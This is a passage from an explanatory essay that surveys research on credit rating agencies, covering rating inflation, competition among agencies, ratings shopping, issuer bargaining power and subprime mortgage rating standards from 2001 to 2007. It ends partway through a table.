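The difference between having one honest agency and two is less than half a percent, and it reverses if sophisticated investors buy the single unit they would still want when the agencies disagree. Inflated ratings do far more harm, and an agency that always inflates is worse than no agency. Bolton and colleagues also prove that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, so whether competition helps depends largely on whether it makes agencies more honest.

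Competition might reduce rating inflation, because an issuer pays each of two agencies only for what its rating adds to the other's. In the example, this lowers the fee for an inflated rating from 0.0585 to 0.021. But competition also lowers future fees. In the two-period version these effects cancel, and two agencies inflate under the same condition as one.

The harm from a second honest agency also depends on the issuer's freedom to hide a rating. If issuers had to buy and publish both, trusting investors would see the disagreement. (The next section deals with this kind of selective disclosure.)

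### What happened when agencies faced new competitors

Fitch's growth in the corporate bond market offers a way to test the effects of competition. Fitch was a small agency until it merged with IBCA in 1997 and bought two more rivals in 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. The growth varied by industry. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water, truck and pipeline transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

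Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this unevenness to compare the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave in different industries from 1995 to 2006. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. Three things happened where Fitch's share was higher:

- **Ratings were more generous.** A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with an increase of 0.19 notches in the average company's rating, as if one company in five had moved up a notch. With controls for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, it was about one in nine.
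- **Ratings told investors less about prices.** The link between ratings and yield spreads was about a third weaker in industries at the 75th percentile of Fitch's share than in those at the 25th.
- **Ratings predicted default less well.** At the 25th percentile, companies with a junk rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with an investment-grade rating. At the 75th, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

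The effect on rating levels was stronger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. This is what one would expect if the agencies were trying to please issuers.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer can add a rating from Fitch but can't avoid the other two. The results fit better with Lo's argument that competition makes a good reputation less valuable.

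Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that its growth followed borrowing or profits, or that defaults were harder to predict from company accounts where Fitch had a larger market share. When they predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone, they found an even larger effect on rating levels, though they advise against relying on the size of that estimate. Their most striking result, the default test, is based on only 186 defaults.

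Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the evidence in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), allowing for the possibility that Fitch's growth and the ratings had a common cause. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels, so the claim that competition inflated company ratings is disputed. Neither paper covers structured finance, where Fitch already had a large presence before the boom.

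The contrary case comes from insurance ratings, where S&P entered A.M. Best's market in the late 1980s with stricter standards. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, used public data to estimate each American property and liability insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that an insurer had to be safer to get a given grade from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best. S&P rated 25 of these insurers in 1992 and over 250 by the end of the decade, so its strictness didn't stop it from finding customers.

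Insurers that bought the stricter second rating tended to be the better ones within each of A.M. Best's grades. It distinguished an unusually strong insurer with an A from a weak one with the same grade. The second rating is worth paying for only if buyers notice the difference. Companies that buy insurance often do, and their brokers may refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A-.

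I think that is the most useful difference between the two cases. An agency can sell strict ratings only if investors can tell a strict A from a lenient one, because otherwise issuers have no reason to pay for the strict one.

### Tranching for trusting buyers

Bolton and colleagues also use trusting investors to explain tranching. In a simplified version of their model, every investor is trusting and the agency's signal is always right. If a deal is bad, the issuer divides it into a senior and a junior tranche and keeps the junior one, which absorbs just enough losses for the senior one to qualify for a good rating. Investors then treat the senior tranche as if it could never default, so they buy too much of it and pay too much.

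Sophisticated investors would gain nothing from tranching, because they could have bought the original investment at a price that reflected its risk. In this model, the only purpose of tranching is to produce a rating that trusting investors will accept.

That conclusion is partly built in, because the model leaves out investors who need a safer bond and are willing to pay for one. In the worked example, with a perfectly accurate signal, the issuer would also lose money, because protecting two units of the senior tranche would cost 0.26 and selling them would bring in only 0.24. The issuer would lose money under any numbers that meet the paper's assumption that uninformed investors won't buy a second unit. The argument describes a plausible motive for tranching, but the model doesn't show that an issuer would act on it.

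### Buyers who need the grade

A bank or insurer may knowingly buy an overrated bond because its regulator relies on the rating. Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris modelled this in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). All investors in their model are rational, but rules favour highly rated bonds, so a high rating is what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency profits most by giving high ratings without investigating issuers. A smaller advantage can make ratings either more or less informative.

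*Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2018) applies a similar idea to tranching. In the model, some investors can buy only bonds rated above a certain level, because of regulation or their own investment rules. Others, such as hedge funds, can buy anything. The agency helps to put together a pool of safe and risky assets, with senior tranches for the restricted investors and junior tranches for the others. Rating inflation means passing off risky assets as safe ones.

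How much of this happens depends on how strict the minimum rating is:

- If it is lax, tranching can make a good enough senior bond from risky assets alone. The pool doesn't need safe assets, so the agency has nothing to fake.
- If it is somewhat stricter, the pool needs safe assets, and the agency can profit by substituting risky ones.
- If it is very strict, substitution is more likely to be discovered, and there may be no inflation at all.

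Josephson and Shapiro suggest that a new market with few rule-bound buyers may need less scrutiny than a mature one. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact pattern, because their 2015 draft reported that stricter requirements for these buyers increase rating inflation, while the later version reports that they reduce it once inflation is possible.

Trusting and rule-bound buyers can produce the same inflated ratings, but they should pay different prices. A trusting buyer pays as if the rating were accurate, while a rule-bound buyer, who only needs the grade, knows the bond is riskier than its rating implies and will want a higher yield than on other bonds with that grade.

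American life insurers are a recent example of the second kind. Their regulators require them to hold capital against each bond according to its rating. Until 2021 the regulators used six categories, and a bond rated A- required the same capital as one rated AAA, 0.39% of its value. A reform that year introduced twenty categories, which lowered the requirement for AAA to 0.16% and raised it for A- to 1.02%. Insurers that bought the riskiest bonds in one of the old categories for their extra yield now had to hold more capital against them.

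Many life insurers turned to bonds with private ratings, which the agency doesn't publish to the whole market. The privately rated share of life insurers' bonds rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers whose capital requirements the reform would have raised most also shifted most toward these bonds, especially if they were short of capital.

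The private ratings were also more generous. When a company had both kinds of bonds in the same quarter, the capital charge on a privately rated bond was about 1.9 percentage points lower than on a comparable publicly rated one. But privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, so buyers were evidently not taking the private ratings at face value.

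Some of the extra yield could compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to resell. But the insurers most affected by the reform wanted the private ratings, since they didn't make a similar move into privately sold bonds with public ratings, which are also hard to resell. The reform made their portfolios safer on paper, but about half of that improvement disappears when Gschossmann and colleagues correct for the inflated ratings.

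## Ratings shopping and complex securities

Published ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest, because the issuer can publish the higher of two ratings and withhold the other. Skreta and Veldkamp show in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this bias depends on how much careful raters disagree.

Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why ratings inflation became a serious concern only in the 2000s, even though issuers had chosen and paid their agencies since the 1970s. They argue that the agencies were by then rating different kinds of securities. Issuers sold less than $10bn of CDOs backed by structured securities in 2000 and nearly $200bn in 2006.

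### The better of two honest ratings

In the model, a rating is an agency's estimate of a security's value, equal to the true value plus a random error that averages zero. A security is more complex if the standard deviation of this error, σ, is larger. A deal with a thousand pages of documents would therefore count as simple if every agency gave it the same rating.

Suppose two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their ratings then differ by about 1.13σ on average. The higher rating is half that distance above the midpoint, and the midpoint is correct on average, so the higher rating overstates the security's quality by an average of about 0.56σ (exactly σ/√π). With three agencies, the highest rating overstates it by an average of about 0.85σ.

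The same arithmetic works for subordination, where a lower number is more generous. Take two $1bn deals that both need 20% subordination for an AAA rating. Agencies' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points for the simple deal and 4 points for the complex one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Average subordination required by | Simple deal | Complex deal |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20.0% | 20.0% |
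| The more lenient of two | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| The most lenient of three | 19.6% | 16.6% |

When issuers can choose among three agencies, they can sell an extra $4m of AAA bonds in the simple deal and an extra $34m in the complex deal. Adding more competing agencies makes this problem worse.

The bias is smaller if the agencies make similar mistakes, and it falls by half when the correlation between their errors is 0.75. If all agencies make the same error, such as underestimating the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, the issuer gains nothing from it by shopping around, but the error can distort the ratings just as much.

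### What the issuer publishes

Hiding a rating also costs the issuer something. Investors pay more when they are less uncertain, and two ratings reduce uncertainty more than one. Leaving out interest and fees, the model's price is

price = expected payoff − k × variance,

where the variance measures investors' remaining uncertainty and k how much they dislike it. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, k is 2.5, and before seeing any rating investors expect a payoff of 10 with a variance of 0.5. An unrated security therefore sells for 8.75. The next table gives the price when the issuer holds a typical pair of ratings, one 0.56σ above the truth and one 0.56σ below it.

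| Noise in each rating (σ) | Price with both published | Price with only the better one published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.988 | 10.031 |
| 1 | 9.375 | 9.355 |
| 3 | 8.875 | 8.905 |
| 10 | 8.762 | 8.784 |

In Skreta and Veldkamp's calculations, ratings bias rises with complexity, measured by σ, and then collapses. When σ is 1, the second rating reassures investors enough to offset its being lower, so the issuer publishes both. Above a σ of about 1.6, the issuer does better to hide the lower rating. When σ is 10, investors give ratings so little weight that even the better one adds only 0.03 to the unrated price, and an issuer won't buy a rating that costs more than that.

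They summarize the result by saying that issuers of simple assets publish all their ratings. This is not quite true of the simplest assets, as the first row shows, but the hidden rating there is only about 0.11 below the published one, so hiding it does little harm. The gap between real pairs of ratings also varies, and a wide enough gap can make hiding the lower rating worthwhile at any level of noise, so the switch from publishing everything to shopping is gradual.

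Shopping may also encourage complexity. An issuer that has to publish every rating does best with a simple security, whereas one that can hide ratings may prefer a security on which opinions vary widely. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, add that complexity makes it easier for issuers to pressure an agency, because a rating that depends on judgment is easier to argue about. The spread of complex securities could thus have increased both shopping and laxity, so we can't tell from its timing alone which mattered more.

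### What investors know

The bias affects prices only if investors fail to correct for it. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that even rational investors might not have corrected for it at first. Most past ratings were of simple assets and had been reliable, so investors who didn't notice the shift to complex securities would keep trusting ratings until enough of those securities had failed. The growth of the CDO market was public knowledge, but investors couldn't easily see how much agencies disagreed about a deal, because rejected ratings stayed private.

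The equations don't fully match this argument, because they describe investors who know how noisy the ratings are and overlook only the issuer's selection. With a σ of 3, such investors overestimate the payoff by just 0.09. If they still believed that σ was 0.1, they would take the published rating almost at face value and overestimate the payoff by 1.66. Investors who fail to notice the new mix could therefore overestimate payoffs by much more than the formal model implies.

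Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, consider investors who understand how issuers choose which ratings to publish. If these investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached, they will assume that a missing rating is bad, so the issuer publishes every rating it receives. If they can't see this, they can't tell whether an issuer with a single good rating bought only that one or hid another.

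In one of their examples, a project costs 1 and pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Four in ten projects are good, and a rating is right 90% of the time. A project with one high rating is worth 1.71. If a second rating is low, the two cancel out and the project is worth 0.80, less than it costs. Issuers with a high first rating seek a second one 68% of the time and hide it if it is low.

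When investors see a single high rating, there is a 31% chance that the issuer has hidden a low one. Well-informed investors allow for this and pay 1.43, which is the right price on average. But an issuer with a hidden low rating can still build a project worth 0.80 and sell it for 1.43, so investors end up funding bad projects. Issuers with nothing to hide get less than their projects are worth.

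Agencies benefit from the secrecy because it leads issuers to buy more ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that agencies would not choose the transparent arrangement on their own, and recommend requiring issuers to disclose the provisional ratings they receive, a reform covered later.

### Did securities with one rating do worse?

If issuers shop for ratings, a security with only one rating is suspect because the issuer may have hidden a worse one. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's example, projects with a single high rating fail 29% of the time when issuers can hide ratings and 14% when they can't. Projects with two high ratings fail only 2% of the time. Even without shopping, then, projects with one high rating fail more often than projects with two, because a second high rating is further evidence of quality. A test that compares securities with one rating to securities with two will therefore tend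 to exaggerate the effect of shopping.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, compared downgrades by number of ratings for 30,499 structured-finance tranches, which were the collateral of 534 CDOs issued in 2005–2007. The raw figures go against the shopping theory. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8% of tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three.

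But issuers may have sought more ratings for the kinds of securities that were hardest to judge. After controlling for security type and date of issue, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. AAA tranches with one rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded than AAA tranches with three. They were also 7.7 points more likely to be downgraded than those with two, but that difference was not statistically significant.

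S&P rated 70% of the tranches with only one rating, and in the full sample its solo ratings performed worst. For CDOs backed by corporate debt, S&P's model assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which made it easier to get a high rating. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible rating changes, and 14 of those deals were rated only by S&P. Their issuers had probably shopped around and chosen S&P because its model was unusually lenient.

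However, this visible kind of shopping can't explain much of the collapse, since tranches with a single rating accounted for only 238 of the 4,938 that agencies downgraded. Benmelech and Dlugosz also doubt that shopping was the main cause, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings.

An issuer that needs two ratings can still shop by approaching all three agencies and dropping the strictest. But it must then meet the stricter of the two remaining standards, which is the middle of the three. If all three agencies are honest and equally strict on average, the middle estimate is right on average, and shopping alone would not reduce the subordination supporting the AAA tranche. If AAA tranches were inflated in ordinary deals with two ratings, the agencies must therefore have been too lenient, whether by mistake or to win business.

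### Did agencies loosen to match a rival?

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish shopping from catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standard to avoid losing a deal to a more lenient rival. They began with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Of the tranches that both Moody's and S&P rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value received AAA from both.

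Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs with two AAA ratings did worse than those with one, although they should have done better if agencies kept to their standards. The odds of an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment or another breach of the deal's terms, were about 63–72% lower for CDOs that only one of the two agencies had rated. Investors had expected CDOs with two ratings to do better, and asked for slightly higher yields on those with one.

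This seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they studied the bonds inside CDOs, and their data stop before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and had ratings up to June 2010. Griffin and colleagues' comparison is also imperfect, because only 11% of the CDOs were rated by just one of the two agencies, and these may have been unusual deals.

The stronger evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions about the collateral. The agencies usually gave the same ratings, even though their estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average and their estimates of the correlation between defaults by 57%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the share of the deal that qualified for AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points.

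The two agencies reached agreement by departing from their models. Suppose S&P's model allowed 70% of a CDO to be AAA and Moody's allowed 80%. The regressions suggest that S&P would exceed its own model's figure by about 7 percentage points more than if the two models had agreed. If Moody's model were the stricter one by the same margin, Moody's would exceed its figure by about 3.5 points more. They didn't discuss their results with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had offered.

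Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager in charge of these CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

An innocent explanation for the adjustments is that S&P may have known something about a deal that its model left out but Moody's model captured. S&P's adjustments also tended to be lower when Moody's model was the stricter one, which we wouldn't expect if S&P were simply catering to issuers. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers usually designed deals around Moody's model, and the final AAA tranches were indeed closer to what that model allowed.

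Later downgrades support the catering explanation. If the adjustments had reflected useful information, they shouldn't have predicted downgrades, but they did for both agencies. S&P also downgraded a CDO by more when it had initially judged the collateral riskier than Moody's had. Laxity therefore seems to have inflated CDO ratings more than shopping among honest agencies did. The two are hard to separate completely, since an agency has little reason to match a rival unless the issuer can take its business there.

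### What the agencies themselves believed

Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, estimated the agencies' private opinions of 591 deals backed by commercial mortgages, such as loans on offices and shops. He treated each deal as an auction in which S&P, Moody's and Fitch each bid the subordination they would require for AAA, and the issuer hired the most lenient agencies, usually two. A lower bid improves an agency's chance of being hired, but understating the risk carries a penalty, which Chu interprets as damage to the agency's reputation.

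The losing bids are secret, so Chu used reports that the winning agencies gave investors just before each sale, which included the agencies' own estimates of the properties' value and income. From these reports and the final deal structures, he estimated how each agency bid, then worked out what it must have believed for that bid to be worthwhile.

Under the winning agencies' implied beliefs, the AAA tranche had an average expected loss of 3.70% over four years. Moody's benchmark for its top grade was 0.001%, and a 3.70% loss corresponds to Baa3, the lowest investment grade. This gap measures laxity rather than shopping, because Chu compared an agency's bid with that agency's own belief, not with the bids the issuer rejected.

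The estimated beliefs also predicted how the mortgages performed. Among deals with the same subordination, those the agencies privately thought were worse later lost more. Buyers of the lower tranches apparently recognized some of this risk, since they demanded higher yields on such deals.

The 3.70% figure is much less certain than the direction of the result. It depends on assumptions about how losses develop and how much agencies dislike misstating a risk. A small change in the estimated volatility of a pool can also greatly change the expected loss on its AAA tranche. By June 2011, after a severe property slump, the average pool had lost only 2.4% of its principal, while lower tranches protected AAA investors against losses of up to nearly a fifth. More losses were to come, but the agencies' real beliefs were probably less bleak than the estimate implies.

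## The bargaining power of large issuers

When Eric Kolchinsky turned down a CDO at Moody's, the banker took it elsewhere and Moody's lost one fee. A bank with dozens of deals a year could threaten to take away far more than one fee, so an agency had a stronger reason to please it.

### Few clients, many deals

Thousands of companies sell bonds, most of them only occasionally, so no single company matters much to a rating agency. A company also can't easily punish S&P or Moody's, because they will rate its bonds anyway. In structured finance, the issuer could leave out any agency, and a few banks controlled most of the business.

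In 2008 the SEC examined a sample of subprime mortgage deals and found that 12 arrangers, the banks that put deals together and sell them, had handled 80% of the deals. CDOs were even more concentrated. CFO magazine reported that 11 of the 26 arrangers behind 368 CDOs handled 92% of the deals. The 12 largest CDO arrangers were also among the 13 largest arrangers of mortgage deals, so a bank that was unhappy with a mortgage rating could withdraw its CDO business from the agency too.

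A client that brought in a tenth of Moody's structured-finance revenue in 2007 paid it about $89m. The agencies' argument that no single fee was worth risking a scandal is much less convincing when an agency could lose a client of this size.

The threat was credible because a strict agency could lose much of its business. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

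Large clients could also bargain over price. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) quote S&P's offer of "alternative fee arrangements for large volume issuers" of corporate bonds, and expect that large issuers of structured products got similar terms. A discount slightly reduces the agency's incentive to please a client, but it shows that the client had the stronger bargaining position.

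A 2004 S&P memorandum gave "Client Value Managers", who managed the commercial relationship with issuers, a role in discussions of rating criteria. The US Justice Department later used the memorandum in its case against the firm, and Efing and Hau (2015) quote it in *Structured debt ratings*.

### Strict to investors, lenient to issuers

Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice-president of Moody's, called the firm's track record "our bread and butter", but Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president, described a deliberate effort to make its culture "business-friendly". An agency could have wanted both a strong track record and a business-friendly culture, since investors value strictness and many issuers value leniency.

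Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models an agency with a public reputation among investors for credibility and a private one among issuers for leniency. The two can coexist because an issuer that gets an AAA rating for a deal it knows to be weak learns at once that the agency is lenient, while investors may not find out until the bonds default years later. The agency has to hide its leniency from investors, because a high rating is worth little to an issuer if investors know that the agency inflates its ratings.

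An agency has more reason to inflate ratings when its business comes from a few large issuers than from many small ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose all issuers' future business is worth 100 to the agency, and each issuer will bring its share only if the agency has been lenient with it. Inflating a rating carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the agency 200, so the expected cost is 10. With five issuers of equal size, pleasing one is worth 20 and the agency inflates, but with fifty, pleasing one is worth only 2 and it does not.

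Frenkel argues that this can explain why mortgage securities and CDOs in particular received inflated ratings. But those products were also newer and more complex than corporate bonds, so their ratings might have been less accurate even with many small issuers.

The argument doesn't depend on private information. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows that an agency can want to seem less accurate even if everyone sees the same reputation. In the model, a good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing. Good products always pass the agency's test, and bad ones pass with probability q. Applying costs sellers φ whether or not they pass, and buyers pay a price equal to the probability that a product is good given that it passed.

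Owners of bad products apply until their expected gain just covers the cost, which means that

q × price = φ.

A stricter test raises the price, which attracts more owners of good products, since some of them would rather keep their products than sell cheaply. But the stricter test also makes applying riskier for owners of bad products.

Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 sellers have good products and that applying costs 0.2. Owners of good products value keeping them at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

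| Chance that a bad product passes | Price after passing | Good applicants | Bad applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 53 | 178 | 231 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 120 | 300 | 420 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 187 | 311 | 498 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| 22% | 0.91 | 284 | 129 | 413 |

The fee is fixed, so the agency wants as many applicants as possible. It earns the most when buyers and sellers think that about 29% of bad products pass. A reputation for greater accuracy than that would drive away more bad sellers than it would attract good ones, so the agency prefers to look more lenient.

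Bouvard and Levy then let the agency secretly adjust its accuracy, at some cost, while the market learns about the agency from its mistakes. An agency with a poor reputation works harder than it otherwise would, and one with too strict a reputation deliberately does worse work. Unlike the agency in Mathis and colleagues' model, it gains nothing immediately by being lenient, because it collects its fee before it reports. Making issuers pay up front would therefore not solve the problem.

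Competition improves accuracy in this model if each seller can use only one agency, because the agency with the better reputation attracts the good sellers and the bad ones follow. If sellers use two agencies at once, each agency has an incentive to be laxer to offset the other's scrutiny. In the version published in 2018, Bouvard and Levy say more cautiously that this may happen. Most structured deals had two or three ratings, so the second case is more relevant.

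Neither result depends on the agency favoring some clients over others, but the agency has the most to gain from leniency toward issuers that could bring it a lot of future business. If this incentive affected ratings, large issuers should have received better ratings than small ones for deals of the same quality.

### Did large issuers get better ratings?

Jie He and colleagues tested this on American mortgage-backed securities sold between 2000 and 2006, excluding those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. They measured an issuer's size by its share of all deals in the previous year. This helps because generous ratings may increase the number of deals an issuer sells in the same year.

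In 2000 the median deal was just over 96% AAA for large and small issuers alike. The AAA share then fell for both groups, but further for small issuers, leaving a gap of about 10 percentage points by 2006. Much of this gap seems to reflect other differences between the deals. He et al. controlled for the differences they could observe and found that an issuer with a tenth of the market had an AAA share only about 1.5–2 percentage points higher than a very small issuer's.

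However, comparing AAA shares can miss favoritism, because an agency can favor an issuer either by requiring less subordination for the same loans or by accepting worse loans at the same subordination. If two deals are both 80% AAA but the loans in one justify only 75%, the comparison won't show that its issuer was favored. An issuer that expects lenient treatment also has good reason to include its worst loans. He and colleagues couldn't observe everything the agencies knew about the loans, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in loan quality.

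He and colleagues therefore examined bond prices. If ratings measured risk equally well for all issuers, bonds with the same rating should have paid similar yields whoever issued them. Buyers who suspected that large issuers got easier treatment would have demanded higher yields on those issuers' bonds. He and colleagues also checked how far prices had fallen by April 2009.

The table compares an issuer with a 10% market share to a very small one. The yield and price figures reflect conditions in 2006, when the market was hottest. The last column controls for each issuer's permanent characteristics, so it relies on changes in an issuer's size over time.

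| What large issuers' deals had | Basic estimate | Allowing for permanent differences between issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger AAA share | 1.5–2 points | no significant difference |
| Higher yield spread on AAA tranches | 13% | 10% |
| Higher yield spread on lower tranches | 10% | 17% |
| Larger price fall on AAA tranches | 10 points | no significant difference |
| Larger price fall on lower tranches | 11 points | still significant |

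A 10% increase in the yield spread is about 15 basis points at the sample's average spread of 147. There was no significant gap outside the boom years. Buyers were evidently somewhat suspicious of large issuers' ratings, although we can't tell from this whether they demanded enough extra yield.

The yield evidence is the strongest part of the study because the result holds in both columns and comes from tens of thousands of tranches. The price data cover only 9,299 tranches, mostly from larger deals, and 45% of those were paid off before the crisis. Even so, the raw difference was large, with prices of tranches issued in 2004–2006 falling by a median of 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones.

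Buyers also seem to have worried about ratings shopping. Among tranches below AAA, those with one rating paid spreads roughly 7–9% higher than those with three, and those with two paid 4–5% more. When agencies published different ratings for the same tranche, its spread was about 10% higher. An issuer could therefore gain from hiding a lower rating, though buyers demanded a higher spread when a rating was missing. Large issuers' tranches were more likely to have a single rating, and in the boom their published ratings differed 14% of the time, compared with 21% for small issuers. This could mean that large issuers shopped more, or that agencies were more willing to match each other's ratings for them.

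### Were their loans just worse?

Large issuers may have had worse loans in ways that the agencies honestly missed. Buyers who knew this would have demanded higher yields, and prices would have fallen further, even if the agencies had not favored large issuers. Large issuers' deals did have more loans from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices later collapsed, and their loans were less spread out geographically.

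Small issuers could also have had a smaller AAA share because they had moved into the riskiest loans. He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, reply that the five largest issuers of 2006 all failed in the crisis, which doesn't suggest that they had kept to the safe loans. This argument is rough, since a firm can fail for many reasons, but the larger price falls on the large issuers' bonds support it.

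Allowing for permanent differences between issuers accounts for a firm that always made bad loans, but not for one that lowered its lending standards in order to grow, because such a firm's market share would rise as its loans got worse. The failures also complicate the price evidence. A bankrupt issuer can't support its old deals, so buyers may have marked down its bonds for that reason as well as for loan quality.

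He and colleagues also report that the effect on performance came mostly through large issuers rather than large underwriters. This slightly weakens the bargaining-power explanation, because large underwriters could also take a lot of business away from the rating agencies. But the two groups overlapped heavily, so their effects may be hard to separate.

The study gives good evidence that ratings erred in large issuers' favor during the boom, but weaker evidence that the agencies did this to keep those issuers' business.

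### The same issuer at different agencies

Efing and Hau test more directly whether agencies favor their best clients by measuring how much business each issuer gave to each agency. Bank of America, for example, brought S&P $157bn of securities to rate between 1999 and 2011 but brought Fitch only $89bn. If agencies do favor their best clients, S&P should have rated the bank's securities more generously than Fitch did. An issuer's overall reputation can't explain such a difference, because it is the same at both agencies.

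Their main sample consists of 672 deals, 620 of them European, and includes other asset-backed securities as well as mortgage bonds. For each deal and agency, they added up the issuer's securities that the agency rated within six months before or after the deal. They also converted each deal's ratings into a single number by estimating the average yield spread for each grade and then averaging these spreads over the deal's tranches, weighted by size. A lower number means better ratings. Unlike the AAA share, this measure also reflects how generously an agency rated the lower tranches.

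Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, after controlling for loan quality and permanent differences between issuers. A one-standard-deviation increase in business, roughly a fourfold rise, lowered the spread implied by the ratings by 41%, or about 4 basis points on an average of 10. (The 41% is a change in logarithms, and the exact percentage is closer to a third.) If investors took the ratings at face value, 4 basis points on the average deal of $2.1bn would save the issuer about $800,000 a year.

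The effect was nearly three times as strong in 2004–2006 as before the boom. It was also stronger for complex deals. The estimates imply almost no favor for a deal with one tranche and more than twice the average for a deal with ten. All three agencies showed the pattern, but it was stronger at S&P and Fitch than at Moody's.

Better loans don't seem to explain it. Efing and Hau controlled for the share of loans in each pool that were at least 90 days behind on payments nine months after the sale, a measure of loan quality the agencies couldn't have known when they rated the deals. Deals from the most important tenth of Moody's clients needed 26% subordination on average for an AAA rating, compared with 33% for all its deals. Yet in the deals with payment data, these clients' loans were slightly worse, with 1.44% badly overdue compared with 1.24% overall. Their deals were also less likely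 to have bond insurance.

It's harder to rule out that generous ratings attracted the business. If an agency's model happens to suit a particular bank's loans, the bank will use that agency more, even if the agency isn't favoring it. The results held when Efing and Hau counted only business after the deal, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since an issuer might reward a generous agency afterwards. Their main comparison is also across an issuer's deals, not just between two agencies' ratings of the same deal, so it may not account for every difference between the deals.

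A 2013 study by Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez found that banks that brought a rating agency more securitization business also got better ratings from it for the banks themselves. This fits favoritism better than it fits issuers choosing the agency whose mortgage model suits their loans. Such a choice wouldn't obviously improve a bank's own rating, but an agency trying to please the client as a whole would have a reason to rate the bank generously.

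### Analysts who join their clients

A large bank can also influence the analyst who rates it because it might later hire that analyst. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left agencies for firms they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms and found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. It found no similar inflation for the other firms they rated, so they don't seem to have been lenient in general.

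But the hope of a better job can also make analysts more careful. Kempf's *The job rating game* (2020) linked analysts' careers to the structured securities they had rated, and found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst who wants to work at a bank may therefore benefit from being known for rating most deals accurately, and from rating that bank's deals generously. Banning analysts from moving to banks could reduce the incentive to favor a future employer, but it could also weaken the incentive to be accurate.

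Analysts who stay at an agency may face similarly mixed incentives. Kisgen, Nickerson, Osborn and Reuter, in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts of corporate debt, but less likely to promote those who downgraded often.

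## How rating standards for subprime mortgage securities changed, 2001 to 2007

Comparing the ratings that different issuers received for securities backed by similar loans can show whether an agency favored its best clients, but not whether it became more lenient toward all issuers at once. Detecting that change requires comparing the ratings of such securities across years.

By the simplest measure, the share of a deal rated AAA, the agencies became stricter. Ashcraft and colleagues found that this share averaged 90.1% for subprime deals in 2001 and 80.3% in 2007, so subordination below AAA roughly doubled. Mathis and colleagues instead reported a rise in the AAA share, but the two papers may have counted different deals. As with large and small issuers, AAA shares can't show whether standards tightened unless loan quality is taken into account.

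Subprime loans did become riskier:

| Year of sale | Average subordination below AAA | Loans with little or no proof of income | Average loan as a share of the house's value | House-price growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.9% | 24.8% | 81.9% | 9.0% |
| 2003 | 13.9% | 33.6% | 83.0% | 8.8% |
| 2004 | 16.5% | 36.8% | 84.0% | 15.6% |
| 2005 | 19.5% | 42.4% | 85.6% | 17.7% |
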